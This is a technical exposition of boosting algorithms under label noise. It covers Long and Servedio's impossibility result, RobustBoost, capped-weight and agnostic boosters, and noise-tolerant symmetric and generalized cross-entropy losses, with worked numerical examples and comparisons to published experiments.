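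The argument about limiting the votes uses a different sample, with two positive points, (2g, -g) and (-g, 2g), and slightly more weight on the first. Equal votes for x1 and x2 would classify both correctly. But if the votes can total at most C, and g is small enough, every possible score is close to zero. Any smooth loss is almost a straight line in that range, so raising a margin that is already positive lowers the loss about as much as correcting a mistake. The booster therefore gives all its votes to x1, which raises the weighted total of the margins most, and misclassifies (-g, 2g) by giving it a negative score.

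This last result shows that a limit fixed in advance can be too tight for some dataset. It has little to do with noise, because the same limit, with the same g, would produce the same mistake if every label were correct. Long and Servedio leave open whether a limit adjusted to the data could make boosting tolerate noise, though they suspect it could not.

### Would a constant term help?

Adding a constant term would fix the failure on the four-point sample. The model could then set h = 0.8 everywhere, which gives every point its best possible score and a stated probability of 0.90. The theorem might therefore seem to depend on an unusual restriction, since most practical classifiers can include a constant.

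However, the constant helps only because all the examples are positive. We can add the mirror image of each one, such as (-1, 0) with a negative label. A mirror image has the same margin as the original under any score a·x1 + b·x2, so the best a and b stay the same and half of the examples are still misclassified. Adding a constant c raises the margins of the positive examples and lowers those of the negative ones by the same amount, so replacing c with -c leaves the total loss unchanged. A convex loss with this symmetry has its minimum at c = 0.

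The mirrored sample would still be easy for stumps, since the question "is x1 above zero?" separates the classes perfectly. Long and Servedio therefore built a harder version for base classifiers that can only answer +1 or -1. It has 21 features with values of +1 or -1, and each feature is a base classifier. The true label y is +1 or -1 with equal odds, and it determines the features in one of three ways:

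- In a quarter of the examples, the large-margin ones, all 21 features equal y.
- In another quarter, the pullers, the first 11 features equal y and the last 10 equal -y.
- In the remaining half, the penalisers, a random 5 of the first 11 features and a random 6 of the last 10 equal y. The other ten equal -y.

An unweighted majority vote of all 21 features classifies every example correctly, by 21 to 0 for the large-margin examples and by 11 to 10 for the rest. But if only the first 11 features vote, the penalisers are misclassified by 6 votes to 5. Noise pushes the booster towards giving those 11 features more weight. With the squared hinge loss and q = 0.1, the weights that minimise the loss are about 0.066 for each of the first 11 features and 0.017 for each of the last 10. The resulting margins are 0.89 for the large-margin examples, 0.56 for the pullers and -0.03 for the penalisers,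 so the penalisers, which are half of the data, are again misclassified.

A constant feature can't help here either. Reversing every feature together with the label produces equally likely data, so the mirrored-sample argument applies. Long and Servedio give no proof for this version, but in their experiments with 10% noise, three convex boosters had average training errors between 27% and 33%.

### Is the loss to blame, or the model?

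The theorem seems to conflict with the properties of proper losses. A booster that completely minimised a proper loss would output the probabilities of the noisy labels. These lie on the same side of 0.5 as the clean probabilities, so the booster should classify every input correctly.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, resolve the conflict by attributing the failure to the model. A proper loss leads to the noisy probability only if the model can represent it, and a linear score often can't. In the four-point sample, the lowest possible total loss is 4 × 0.36, or 1.44, while the best linear score has a total loss of 2.97. A linear score can easily fit the clean labels because large scores aren't penalized, but no linear score can match the probabilities that noise produces.

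Mansour and colleagues designed a more general convex booster to separate the loss from the model. Like other boosters, it reweights the examples according to the slope of the loss, but a new vote may apply to only part of the input space. The same loss and boosting scheme can therefore produce different models. If every vote applies everywhere, the result is a linear combination like AdaBoost's. If each vote applies to one leaf of a growing tree, the result is a decision tree. If votes apply to the neighbourhoods of individual examples, the result is a nearest-neighbour classifier.

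With linear scores, this booster fails on the four points as before. A decision tree begins as a single leaf that covers all inputs. The first step sets its score to 0.8, which gives the correct noisy probability of 0.90 at every point, so no further steps are needed. This leaf is equivalent to the constant term, but a tree can also handle the mirrored sample, where one split at x1 = 0 gives leaves with scores of 0.8 and -0.8. A nearest-neighbour classifier that keeps a separate score for each distinct point can also reach the right value at each one.

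Mansour and colleagues conclude that neither the loss nor the algorithm is to blame for the failure under random label noise. A natural objection is that one could equally well keep the linear model and change the loss.

At q = 0.1, the score 20x1 makes as few mistakes on the recorded labels as any score can, while 0.901x1 + 1.678x2 makes many more. The failure requires both a convex loss and a model too simple to represent the noisy probabilities, so changing either can prevent it.

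Their demonstration also leaves out one of the main dangers of noisy labels, which is that a model can fit individual wrong labels. The booster trains on the whole domain, with true and wrong labels in their exact proportions at every input. Real training sets usually contain each input once, with a single label that may be wrong. A large tree can fit one flipped label by giving it a leaf of its own, but a score with two votes isn't flexible enough to fit it.

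In the 21-feature problem, each class has 462 × 210, or 97,020, possible penalisers, while a training set like Long and Servedio's contains about 2,000 from the two classes combined. A tree that gave each of these its own leaf would copy the wrong labels along with the right ones and learn nothing about the other inputs. Dietterich's boosted trees were far more flexible than scores that are linear in the inputs, yet even a little noise made them do worse than bagged trees. A richer model therefore removes the obstacle in the theorem but makes overfitting easier.

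### What happens with a rich model and unlimited data

Statisticians call a method consistent if its error rate approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve as the training set grows. Bartlett and Traskin (2007), in *AdaBoost is Consistent*, proved this for AdaBoost with early stopping after n^(1-ε) rounds, where n is the number of training examples and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The proof allows noisy labels. Symmetric noise doesn't change which classifier is best, so under such noise AdaBoost also approaches the lowest possible error on the true labels.

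The result requires the base classifiers to have a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many points they can label in every possible way. Their weighted votes must also be able to bring the expected exponential loss as close as we like to the lowest value any function can reach. Decision trees with d + 1 leaves, where d is the number of input features, meet this second condition for every distribution of the data. For the 21-feature problem, AdaBoost with 22-leaf trees would therefore eventually learn the right classifier despite the noise.

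Long and Servedio point out that their sample violates the richness condition, so the two theorems are compatible. With their linear scores, the only options are many errors with small losses or a few with large losses. A richer model can keep the loss on every error small by giving all inputs modest scores, as h = 0.8 does for the four points.

The guarantee is weak for datasets of realistic size. Even when the base classifiers suit the problem well, Bartlett and Traskin's bound on the excess error shrinks only in proportion to (ln n)^(-1/4), so going from a thousand examples to a million reduces it by about 16%. The actual excess error may shrink much faster.

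The theorem also doesn't determine when to stop on a given dataset. With 10,000 examples, an ε of 0.5 means 100 rounds and an ε of 0.1 means about 4,000, and the proof covers both schedules. Wyner and colleagues' 1,000 rounds on 5,000 examples would fit a schedule with an ε of about 0.19, so their advice to run many rounds doesn't contradict the result. Bartlett and Traskin cite cases where AdaBoost fits every training label after roughly n² ln n rounds and is no longer consistent. They don't know what happens for numbers of rounds between these schedules and n² ln n.

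Their proof also works for the squared loss (1-m)², but not for log loss or the squared hinge loss. *Boosting with the Logistic Loss is Consistent* (Telgarsky, 2013) covers log loss and similar losses with a bounded slope. The squared hinge loss has an unbounded slope, so this result doesn't cover it either.

### How far the theorem reaches

Long and Servedio's theorem shows that no convex loss of this kind lets boosting tolerate a given noise rate with every set of base classifiers and every dataset they can separate. More data wouldn't change this, because the booster in the theorem already has the exact noisy distribution.

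But the theorem's dataset depends on the loss and the noise rate, so the theorem doesn't show that any given dataset is vulnerable at every noise rate. For the same four points with g = 0.05, lowering the noise from 10% to 1% moves the minimum of the squared hinge loss to about 7.24x1 + 1.37x2, which classifies all four correctly. To make the booster fail at 1% noise, the points have to be closer to the boundary, for instance with g = 0.02. Long and Servedio therefore leave open the possibility that boosters may tolerate noise up to a rate that depends on g, and they note that some "smooth" boosters tolerate even malicious noise up to such a rate.

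The theorem also doesn't show how often real data resemble its samples. On Mazuelas and Álvarez's ordinary datasets, 10% noise did far less damage to AdaBoost and LogitBoost. Long and Servedio don't claim that their proof applies directly to every published version of these algorithms, since details such as step size differ. XGBoost and similar libraries differ further because they shrink each step and usually boost trees with several splits.

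The theorem does not apply to methods outside the convex framework. Some boosters build a branching program, which is like a decision tree except that separate branches can merge again, and these provably tolerate symmetric noise at any rate below one half. On the four-point sample with a noise rate below 25%, such a booster eventually exceeds 75% accuracy, so it classifies all four points correctly.

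## Which changes to boosting make it tolerate wrong labels?

Long and Servedio proved that ordinary convex boosting has no general guarantee under label noise, so a method that has one must drop part of the standard algorithm or assume more about the base learner. Researchers have mostly tried either to stop fitting examples that stay far on the wrong side of the boundary or to cap the weight that any example can receive.

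### Giving up on hopeless examples

Freund's boost-by-majority, from 1995, fixes the number of rounds in advance and gives every base classifier one vote. It assumes that each classifier's weighted error is at most 1/2 - γ, where γ is the classifier's advantage over a coin. Each example then has a "potential", which is the probability that the final majority gets it wrong if every remaining vote is right with probability 1/2 + γ. Cheamanunkul and colleagues give the formula, which works backwards from the last round:

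potential now = (1/2 + γ) × (potential after a right vote) + (1/2 - γ) × (potential after a wrong vote).

An example's weight is the difference between those two later potentials, which is the chance that the current vote decides the outcome. Suppose γ = 0.1 and five rounds remain, including the current one. An example with equal numbers of right and wrong votes has a weight of 0.35, as does one that is two votes behind. The weight is 0.13 at four votes behind, and it is zero at six because five right votes would still leave the example behind. Of these four examples, AdaBoost would give the last one the most weight.

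Early in training, an example can fall further behind before boost-by-majority reduces its weight. With 101 rounds left, the weight peaks for examples about 20 votes behind, since an example gains about 20 votes on average over 100 rounds. A legitimate email mislabeled as spam will usually keep falling behind, because most good rules vote against its label, and it eventually stops influencing the training.

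BrownBoost, which Freund published in 2001, gives accurate classifiers larger votes. It replaces the count of rounds with a continuous "time" that advances by a different amount in each round, and stops when the time runs out. The user sets a target error rate, the share of training examples the ensemble may misclassify. With a target of zero, BrownBoost becomes AdaBoost.

### How RobustBoost works

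RobustBoost is Freund's 2009 variant of BrownBoost. It tries to minimise the number of training examples with a margin below some goal θ, instead of the number with a margin below zero. Time t runs from 0 to 1, and the potential of an example with margin m is

potential = 1 - S((m - μ(t))/σ(t)),

where S is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. As t approaches 1, the centre μ moves to θ and the width σ shrinks to a small constant, usually 0.1. The potential starts as a gentle slope and ends as almost a step, close to 1 for margins below θ and close to 0 above it.

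An example's weight is the steepness of this curve at its margin, which gives a bell shape, exp(-(m-μ)²/σ²). (Freund prints 2σ² in the denominator, but that doesn't match the slope of the potential he defines.) For an error target of 14% and θ = 0.2, the weights as a share of their peak are:

| Margin m | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
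| -1 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| -2 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| -3 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Early in training, RobustBoost gives the most weight to the examples that the ensemble gets wrong, as ordinary boosting does. Near the end, only examples close to the boundary have much weight. RobustBoost also shrinks all the scores a little in every round, so its margins are on a different scale from AdaBoost's.

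In RobustBoost, the average potential over the training set starts at the error target. Each round, the algorithm chooses the new classifier's vote and the time step together so that this average doesn't change. At t = 1 the potential is nearly a step function, so the share of examples with a margin below θ must roughly equal the target. If the target is too low for the data, t almost stops advancing and the run never finishes.

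Setting the target slightly too low can cause many errors. Cheamanunkul and colleagues tried targets two percentage points below and above the true noise rate on the 21-feature problem. With the lower target, RobustBoost got 40% of the true training labels wrong at 10% noise, 34% at 20% and 28% at 30%. With the higher target, it got none wrong at any of these noise rates. BrownBoost with the higher target also got none wrong at 20% and 30% noise, but it got 14% wrong at 10%.

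When the noise rate is unknown, one suggested heuristic is to start with a target of zero and raise it a little whenever the run gets stuck. With it, RobustBoost's error on the true labels of new examples was 1%, 5% and 12% at the three noise rates, while AdaBoost's stayed at 23% to 24%.

### Does giving up work?

Freund first tested RobustBoost on the same 21-feature problem, using ten datasets of 800 examples with 10% of the labels flipped. Error on the training examples, measured against their clean labels, was 24.3% for AdaBoost, 22.6% for LogitBoost, and 5.5% for RobustBoost with θ = 0 or 0.9% with θ = 0.2. After 100 rounds, RobustBoost gave almost no weight to the large-margin examples, whether or not their labels were flipped. These examples keep the convex boosters stuck at a bad solution, so giving them little weight let RobustBoost concentrate on the others.

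This problem was built to defeat convex boosters, so a large win on it was likely. Freund's other test used a problem from David Mease and Abraham Wyner. Each input has 20 random numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is positive if the first five add up to at least 2.5. He trained stumps on 2,000 examples and tested them on 2,000 more. The table shows the error against clean labels:

| Noise | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | RobustBoost | RobustBoost, low scores set aside |
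|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5% | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 15.6% | 11.2% | 6.5% | 2.4% |

For the last column, Freund set aside the test cases whose scores were between −θ and θ, where θ was 1. These were 10.5% of the cases at 10% noise and 10.2% at 20% noise. We calculate from the totals that RobustBoost got about 33% of these cases wrong at 10% noise and about 43% at 20%. The size of the score therefore separated fairly reliable answers from ones little better than guesses, even though the training labels were noisy.

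This is early, limited evidence that the margin can serve as a confidence signal. The data were synthetic, and all of the difficulty was near a single boundary, where low scores are expected. The test inputs all resembled the training data. Freund also didn't set aside low-scoring cases for AdaBoost or LogitBoost, so the experiment doesn't show that RobustBoost's scores are a better signal than theirs. He says the method needs more experiments, including some on real data.

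Cheamanunkul and colleagues later compared RobustBoost with AdaBoost on a satellite-image dataset, using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. With 4,504 training examples and no added noise, AdaBoost was slightly ahead, at 0.983 to RobustBoost's 0.976. With 20% noise, RobustBoost was ahead by 0.972 to 0.968, and by 0.966 to 0.946 when there were only 1,126 training examples. On a face-detection dataset, all the methods scored above 0.998. RobustBoost's gains are much smaller than those on the artificial problems, and the result without added noise suggests that giving up on examples can make the scores slightly worse. A correctly labelled but unusual example also stays on the wrong side for many rounds, and RobustBoost cannot tell it from a mislabelled one.

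### Capping the weights

Carlos Domingo and Osamu Watanabe's MadaBoost (2000) gives an example with margin m the weight exp(-m), as AdaBoost does, but caps the weight at 1. Rocco Servedio's smooth boosting (2003) generalizes this cap. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) describes smooth boosting as boosting in which no single example receives too large a share of the total weight.

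This limits the share of the total weight that wrongly labelled examples can hold, which AdaBoost does not do. Suppose N examples have weights between 0 and 1 with an average of d, so the total weight is dN. If a fraction q of the labels are wrong, those qN examples weigh at most 1 each, so their share of the total is at most q/d. With 5% wrong labels and an average weight of 0.5, the share is at most 10%. Flipping those labels can therefore change a rule's weighted error by at most 10 percentage points. A rule with an error of 0.35 on the true labels has an error of at most 0.45 on the recorded ones, so the base learner can still identify it as better than chance.

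The bound weakens as the average weight falls, so the cap is not enough by itself. In the earlier example with 5 wrong labels out of 100, if the first rule again gets a vote of 1.47, the wrong labels hold 19% of the total weight under MadaBoost, compared with half under AdaBoost. But the vote that minimises MadaBoost's loss is 2.94, which raises their share to half. MadaBoost's loss is also convex and meets the conditions of Long and Servedio's theorem, so minimising it completely is no safer in general than using LogitBoost. A smooth booster has to keep its steps small and stop before the average weight gets too low.

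### What is provable for random noise

Adam Kalai and Rocco Servedio's 2003 algorithm is one of the branching-program boosters that tolerate symmetric noise. It runs in polynomial time and needs a base learner that stays slightly better than chance when its training labels have this kind of noise. Its error on the true labels can get as close as we like to the noise rate q.

With q = 0.2, this guarantee allows one wrong answer in five on clean data, even when a perfect rule exists. Kalai and Servedio also proved that no efficient booster can guarantee a lower error rate if it treats the base learner as a black box, meaning that it only supplies examples and receives classifiers. Their booster also depends on the noise being uniform. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain that a rule's advantage on the recorded labels is proportional to its advantage on the true ones under uniform noise, but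 not when some inputs are noisier than others.

### Noise that varies by input

Under Massart noise, each label is flipped with a probability that depends on the input and never exceeds a bound η below one half. An adversary may choose these probabilities, and the learner doesn't know them.

Diakonikolas and colleagues built the first efficient booster for this setting. Its base learner must have an error of at most 1/2 - γ on the recorded labels for any distribution of inputs and any Massart noise with a bound below 1/2 - α. The booster's error on these labels is then at most η(1 + O(α)), which is close to η when α is small. The number of rounds is proportional to log²(1/η)/γ², and the running time is polynomial.

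The booster starts from MadaBoost's capped weights, but these can break the Massart condition. Suppose an input has a flip rate of 0.3 and the ensemble already favours its true label. As the score grows, correctly labelled copies of this input lose weight, while wrongly labelled copies stay at 1. Once the score passes about 0.85, the wrongly labelled copies have more total weight, so the flip rate in the base learner's weighted data is above one half and the guarantee no longer applies.

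The booster therefore withholds every example whose score is far from zero, whatever its label. It then measures the ensemble's error on the withheld examples. If the error is clearly above η, the ensemble is overconfident on these examples, so the booster moves all the scores towards zero and can train on the withheld examples again. RobustBoost also ends up ignoring examples far from the boundary.

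The guarantee's main weakness is that it depends on the highest flip rate rather than the average. Suppose handwritten forms make up 1% of the data, and annotators mislabel 30% of them but label everything else correctly. Only 0.3% of all labels are wrong, yet the guarantee still allows an error of about 30%. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that no efficient black-box booster can avoid this if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography relies on them.

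### Assuming nothing about the labels

Agnostic boosting makes no assumption about how the labels arise. It guarantees an error at most ε above that of the best rule in some reference class, such as all rules of a certain form. It can't guarantee a low error, because the labels could be pure chance.

Handling wrong labels this way demands more of the base learner. *Sample-Efficient Agnostic Boosting* (Ghai and Singh, 2024) states the requirement in terms of correlation, which is one minus twice the error. For any distribution of examples and labels, the base learner must achieve at least γ times the correlation of the best reference rule, minus a small tolerance. If the best rule has an error of 20%, its correlation is 0.6. With γ = 0.1, the base learner needs a correlation of 0.06, or an error of 47%.

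The base classifiers in Long and Servedio's four-point sample don't satisfy this condition. When the penalisers carry 79.4% of the weight and the puller 15.9%, all correctly labelled, and the large-margin point carries the remaining 4.8% with the wrong label, the rule "always positive" has a correlation of 0.90 with the labels, while x1 and x2 both have a correlation of exactly zero. So agnostic boosters can use a convex loss without contradicting the theorem. Unlike ordinary boosters, they also add a step that pushes every score towards zero when the base learner makes too little progress.

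For symmetric noise, the agnostic guarantee is stronger than Kalai and Servedio's. If the reference class contains the true rule, an excess error of ε on the recorded labels means an error of at most ε/(1-2q) on the true ones. With a noise rate of q = 0.2 and ε = 0.03, that bound is 5%, compared with 20% under Kalai and Servedio's guarantee. However, the agnostic guarantee is always relative to the best rule for the recorded labels, which may not be the best rule for the true labels when the noise is class-dependent.

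Recent work has mostly tried to reduce the amount of data required. Varun Kanade and Adam Kalai gave an efficient method in 2009, and Ghai and Singh's 2024 method reuses examples between rounds to need fewer. da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting*, nearly reached the theoretical minimum, but with an exponential number of calls to the base learner. In the same year, Ghai and Singh (2025), in *Sample-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Unlabeled Data*, reached it efficiently for labelled data by adding unlabelled examples. da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026), in *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, need no unlabelled data and avoid the exponential cost in the number of examples. The numbers below are for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, logarithms and the complexity of the base classifiers:

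| Method | Labelled examples | Number | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanade and Kalai, 2009 | 1/(γε)⁴ | 1.6 billion | Polynomial |
| Ghai and Singh, 2024 | 1/(γε)³ | 8 million | Polynomial |
| Ghai and Singh, 2025 | 1/(γε)², plus 1/(γε)³ unlabelled | 40,000, plus 8 million unlabelled | Polynomial |
| da Cunha and colleagues, 2025 | 1/(γε)² | 40,000 | Exponential |
| da Cunha and colleagues, 2026 | 1/(γε)² | 40,000 | Polynomial if the base learner's parameters are fixed |

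The condition in the last row matters in practice because the exponent of the running time grows with the number of examples the base learner needs per call and with the inverse square of its advantage. If the base learner needs 50 examples and the relevant advantage is 0.1, the exponent is already in the thousands, so the result only shows what is possible in principle.

In every round of the method with unlabelled data, half of the base learner's training data comes from the original labelled examples, which keep their labels and equal weights throughout. The other half consists of unlabelled inputs, to which the booster assigns labels that tend to contradict the ensemble's current answers. The more confident the ensemble is in an answer, the more often the assigned label contradicts it. This directs the base learner to what the ensemble hasn't learned yet, without ever increasing the weight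 of a mislabelled example.

Experiments on agnostic boosters are scarce. Ghai and Singh (2024) tested three of them with stumps on six standard datasets. Their new method's accuracy hardly changed as training noise rose from zero to 20%, going from 87% to 88% on a diabetes dataset and from 91% to 90% on a waveform dataset. But they did not compare the boosters with AdaBoost or bagging. Some results are also odd. For example, the accuracy of Kanade and Kalai's method on a spam dataset rose from 69% without added noise to 84% with 20% noise. Differences in tuning may explain part of this.

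### Guarantees about errors, not probabilities

All of these guarantees concern how often the ensemble picks the wrong label, which depends only on the sign of its score. Halving every score would not affect the guarantees, but it would change the probabilities computed from the scores.

The loss determines how much the scores can tell us about probabilities. MadaBoost's ideal score is the log-odds of a positive recorded label, so a perfect fit would recover the noisy probability. But the proofs for capped boosters don't require a near-perfect fit, and stopping early for robustness may leave the scores well short of one. RobustBoost's final potential gives less information even in the ideal case, because any score well above θ is about equally good for inputs with noisy probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99.

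## Do noise-robust losses still give correct probabilities?

Replacing a booster's loss with one whose minimiser stays the same when labels flip is an alternative to changing how the booster weights its examples. Some of these losses work without an estimate of the noise rate, but probabilities can no longer be recovered from their scores. Methods that do recover the clean-label probabilities require a known noise rate.

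### Losses that cancel symmetric noise

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, give a simple symmetry condition for noise tolerance. A loss is symmetric if its values for a positive label and a negative label add up to the same constant C, whatever score the model gives the input.

Suppose the model's loss on the true label is L. With probability 1-q the recorded label is the true one, and the loss stays at L. With probability q it is the other label, and the loss is C-L. The expected loss on the recorded label is therefore

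(1-q)L + q(C-L) = (1-2q)L + qC.

The same relation holds for averages over all the data. With q = 0.2 and C = 1, a model with a clean loss of 0.10 has a noisy loss of 0.26, and one with a clean loss of 0.30 has a noisy loss of 0.38. If q is below one half, the noise shrinks the differences in loss between models without changing their order, so the model with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on clean labels. This is true for any set of models, including the linear scores in Long and Servedio's theorem.

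The error rate meets the condition with C = 1, but it is hard to minimise because a small change in the score usually leaves it unchanged. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(m)) for a margin m, is a smooth substitute. Models that output probabilities can use the absolute error, which is one minus the probability given to the recorded label. Log loss does not meet the condition, because its values for the two labels add up to 1.39 if the model outputs 0.5 and to 2.41 if it outputs 0.9. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) extends the condition to several classes, where the losses for all the possible labels have to add up to a constant.

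The guarantee is weaker for other kinds of noise. If the flip rate varies between inputs, Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry's guarantee requires the best model to have zero loss on clean labels. If that model's clean loss is a small number ε, training on noisy labels gives a clean loss of at most ε/(1-2q), where q is now the highest flip rate. If the highest flip rate is 40%, this bound is 5ε. If the flip rate depends on the class and the rates are known, they reweight the classes. For example, if annotators miss 30% of positives and never mislabel a negative, multiplying the loss on every recorded negative by 0.54 restores the guarantee.

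Symmetric losses don't fit well with boosting. Boosting weights each example by the slope of the loss at its margin, and a smooth symmetric loss has the same slope at m and -m. Examples with margins of -3 and 3 therefore get the same weight, so boosting no longer concentrates on misclassified examples. Under the sigmoid loss, both weigh 0.045, while an example on the boundary weighs 0.25. As in RobustBoost, the weights form a bell shape and the loss isn't convex.

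### The unhinged loss

A convex loss that never falls below zero can't be symmetric unless it is constant. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) therefore lets the loss go below zero. Its "unhinged" loss is 1-m, where m is the margin, so the values for the two labels are 1-m and 1+m, which add to 2. The paper proves that this is the only convex symmetric loss, apart from rescaled and shifted versions. Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't apply to it because large correct margins produce large negative losses, which offset the losses on flipped copies of the same examples.

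Larger scores can keep lowering the loss without limit, so the size of the weights in the score has to be limited. If the limit is on the sum of their squares, the best linear score has weights proportional to the average of label times input. Symmetric noise multiplies this average by 1-2q and leaves its direction unchanged. For the four points on which the convex boosters failed, the average is (0.2875, 0.0375) with clean labels and (0.23, 0.03) with 10% noise. Used as weights, both averages classify all four points correctly.

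van Rooyen and colleagues tested the loss on a version of this sample with a wider margin, using 800 training examples and 125 repetitions. The hinge loss, max(0, 1-m), led to an average error of 15% at 10% noise and 42% at 40% noise. The unhinged loss had an error of zero at both rates. On one real dataset, its error was 19% with no noise, 10% noise and 20% noise, while the error of the hinge loss rose from 5% to 15% and then 21%. Noise up to 20% did not hurt the unhinged loss on this dataset, but its error was nearly four times as high as the hinge loss's when the labels were clean.

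*The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) shows that a classifier trained with the unhinged loss can be as bad as guessing even without noise, so the loss's robustness guarantee only means that noise does no additional harm. The paper's example has three positive points, (1, 0), (0.05, 0.999) and (0.05, -0.10), with half of the weight on the last one. The first coordinate alone classifies all three correctly. But the unhinged classifier uses the weighted average of the points, about (0.288, 0.200), as its coefficients. This gives the last point a score of -0.006, so half of the data is misclassified.

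Squared error, (1-m)², has the same limitation. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, found that it tolerates symmetric noise, although it is not a symmetric loss. On the original four-point sample with clean labels, its minimiser is the score 1.126x1 + 2.097x2, which gets both penalisers wrong. With 10% noise, the minimiser is 0.8 times this score, so it makes the same mistakes.

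The unhinged loss also has a constant slope, so a booster that used it would never change the example weights. As Long and Servedio point out, the base learner could then return the same classifier in every round, and the ensemble would effectively have one member.

van Rooyen and colleagues found that a strong enough limit on the squared weights makes other convex losses behave like the unhinged loss. The limit keeps all scores close to zero, where any smooth loss is almost a straight line. Strongly regularised logistic regression is therefore nearly as tolerant of symmetric noise, but its scores are so small that all its probabilities are close to 0.5.

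### What happens to an input with p = 0.7

Suppose an input's clean label is 1 with probability 0.7, and the model outputs u as its estimate of that probability. On clean labels, the expected absolute error is 0.7(1-u) + 0.3u, or 0.7 - 0.4u. The best output is 1, which gives an error of 0.30, while the correct 0.7 gives 0.42. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the probability of a 1 falls to 0.62 and the expected error becomes 0.62 - 0.24u, which is still lowest at u = 1. The noise doesn't change the best output, but that output would also be 1 if the clean label were 1 with probability 0.51, so it isn't a correct estimate of the probability.

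Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, show that the score that minimises any symmetric loss indicates which class is more likely, but not by how much. They warn against using such losses where a system needs a measure of confidence, for instance to decline difficult cases. Log loss and squared error do allow the probability to be recovered, but on noisy data it is the probability of the noisy label. The hinge loss does not allow this, and it is not robust to noise either.

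With q = 0.2, an ideal model trained with log loss outputs 0.62 for our input, which is off by 8 points, while one trained with absolute error is off by 30. For an input with a clean probability of 0.95, log loss is off by 18 points and absolute error by only 5. At this noise rate, absolute error is more accurate when the clean probability is above about 0.86 or below about 0.14. A symmetric loss can therefore look well calibrated on a task with few ambiguous inputs but be poorly calibrated on a task with more of them.

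In *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, Olmin and Lindsten (2021) conclude that neither proper losses nor symmetric ones guarantee calibration to the true labels. They argue that there is no theoretical reason to prefer a symmetric loss for a flexible model, because under symmetric noise an ideal fit with log loss also picks the right class. This argument doesn't apply to models that can't represent the noisy probabilities, such as the linear scores in Long and Servedio's theorem.

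Olmin and Lindsten also tested whether a symmetric loss prevents overfitting. They trained networks with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits, with up to 50% of the labels flipped. With log loss, the networks learned nearly all the wrong labels within 500 passes through the data, and their accuracy on clean test images fell. With the absolute error, test accuracy stayed high. But when they took the weights of the overfitted networks and continued training with the absolute error, the networks still overfitted and reached a lower training loss than those with a random start. The absolute error had seemed robust because training got stuck before reaching the minimum, so the symmetry condition doesn't explain the high test accuracy.

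Symmetric losses can still produce a useful ranking. Charoenphakdee and colleagues apply the loss to the difference between the scores of two examples, one labeled positive and the other negative. Label noise then only rescales and shifts the expected loss, so it doesn't change the best ranking. One could use a batch of clean labels to convert this ranking into probabilities.

### A compromise between log loss and absolute error

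Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a family of losses that covers the range between the two. If u is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, the loss is

β(1 - u^(1/β)).

The loss equals the absolute error at β = 1 and approaches log loss as β grows. This notation comes from *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026).

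An intermediate loss is easier to train with than the absolute error. Suppose a model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.01. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is 0.99 for log loss, 0.099 for the intermediate loss with β = 2, and 0.0099 for the absolute error. Every such example, including the mislabelled ones, therefore has a large effect on a model trained with log loss. With the absolute error the effect is so small that the model may never learn correctly labelled examples that it initially gets wrong.

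For β above 1, the best output multiplies the log-odds of the recorded label by β/(β-1). With β = 2 it doubles them, which makes the model overconfident on clean labels. Label noise pulls the log-odds towards zero, so the two distortions partly cancel:

| Clean probability | β = 2, clean labels | Log loss, q = 0.2 | β = 2, q = 0.2 | Absolute error, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1 |
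| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 1 |

At 20% noise, β = 2 comes within about three points of the clean probability in all three rows, but only because the two settings happen to match. At 40% noise, the same loss would turn 0.95 into 0.67. For probabilities near one half, the distortions cancel if β = 1/(2q), but choosing β this way requires knowing q, and if q is known, the probabilities can be corrected exactly.

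An intermediate loss preserves the information about probabilities that the absolute error destroys. If the fit is ideal, dividing the model's log-odds by β/(β-1) recovers the probability of the noisy label.

With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, these losses are not convex, and they tend to underfit complex datasets. To address this, Bondugula and colleagues (2026) propose a convex version that minimises the loss under the worst label distribution compatible with certain averages in the training data. On large benchmark datasets with deep networks, they report better calibration than with the original method, particularly under label noise, along with strong accuracy and faster convergence. This evidence is useful because many tests of noise-robust training measure only accuracy. However, the best output of the new method also depends on β, so good calibration at one noise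 rate may not carry over to another.

### Backward correction

If the noise rate is known, one can correct the loss itself. van Rooyen and colleagues restate a formula that Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013:

corrected loss = ((1-q) × loss on the recorded label - q × loss on the other label)/(1-2q).

For q = 0.2, the corrected loss is 0.8 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.2 times the loss on the other label, all divided by 0.6. Suppose the true label is positive and the model outputs 0.9, so the log loss is 0.105 for a positive label and 2.303 for a negative one. The corrected loss is -0.63 if the recorded label is positive and 3.04 if it is negative. The recorded label is positive 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (-0.63) + 0.2 × 3.04, which equals the loss on the true label, 0.105, up to rounding.

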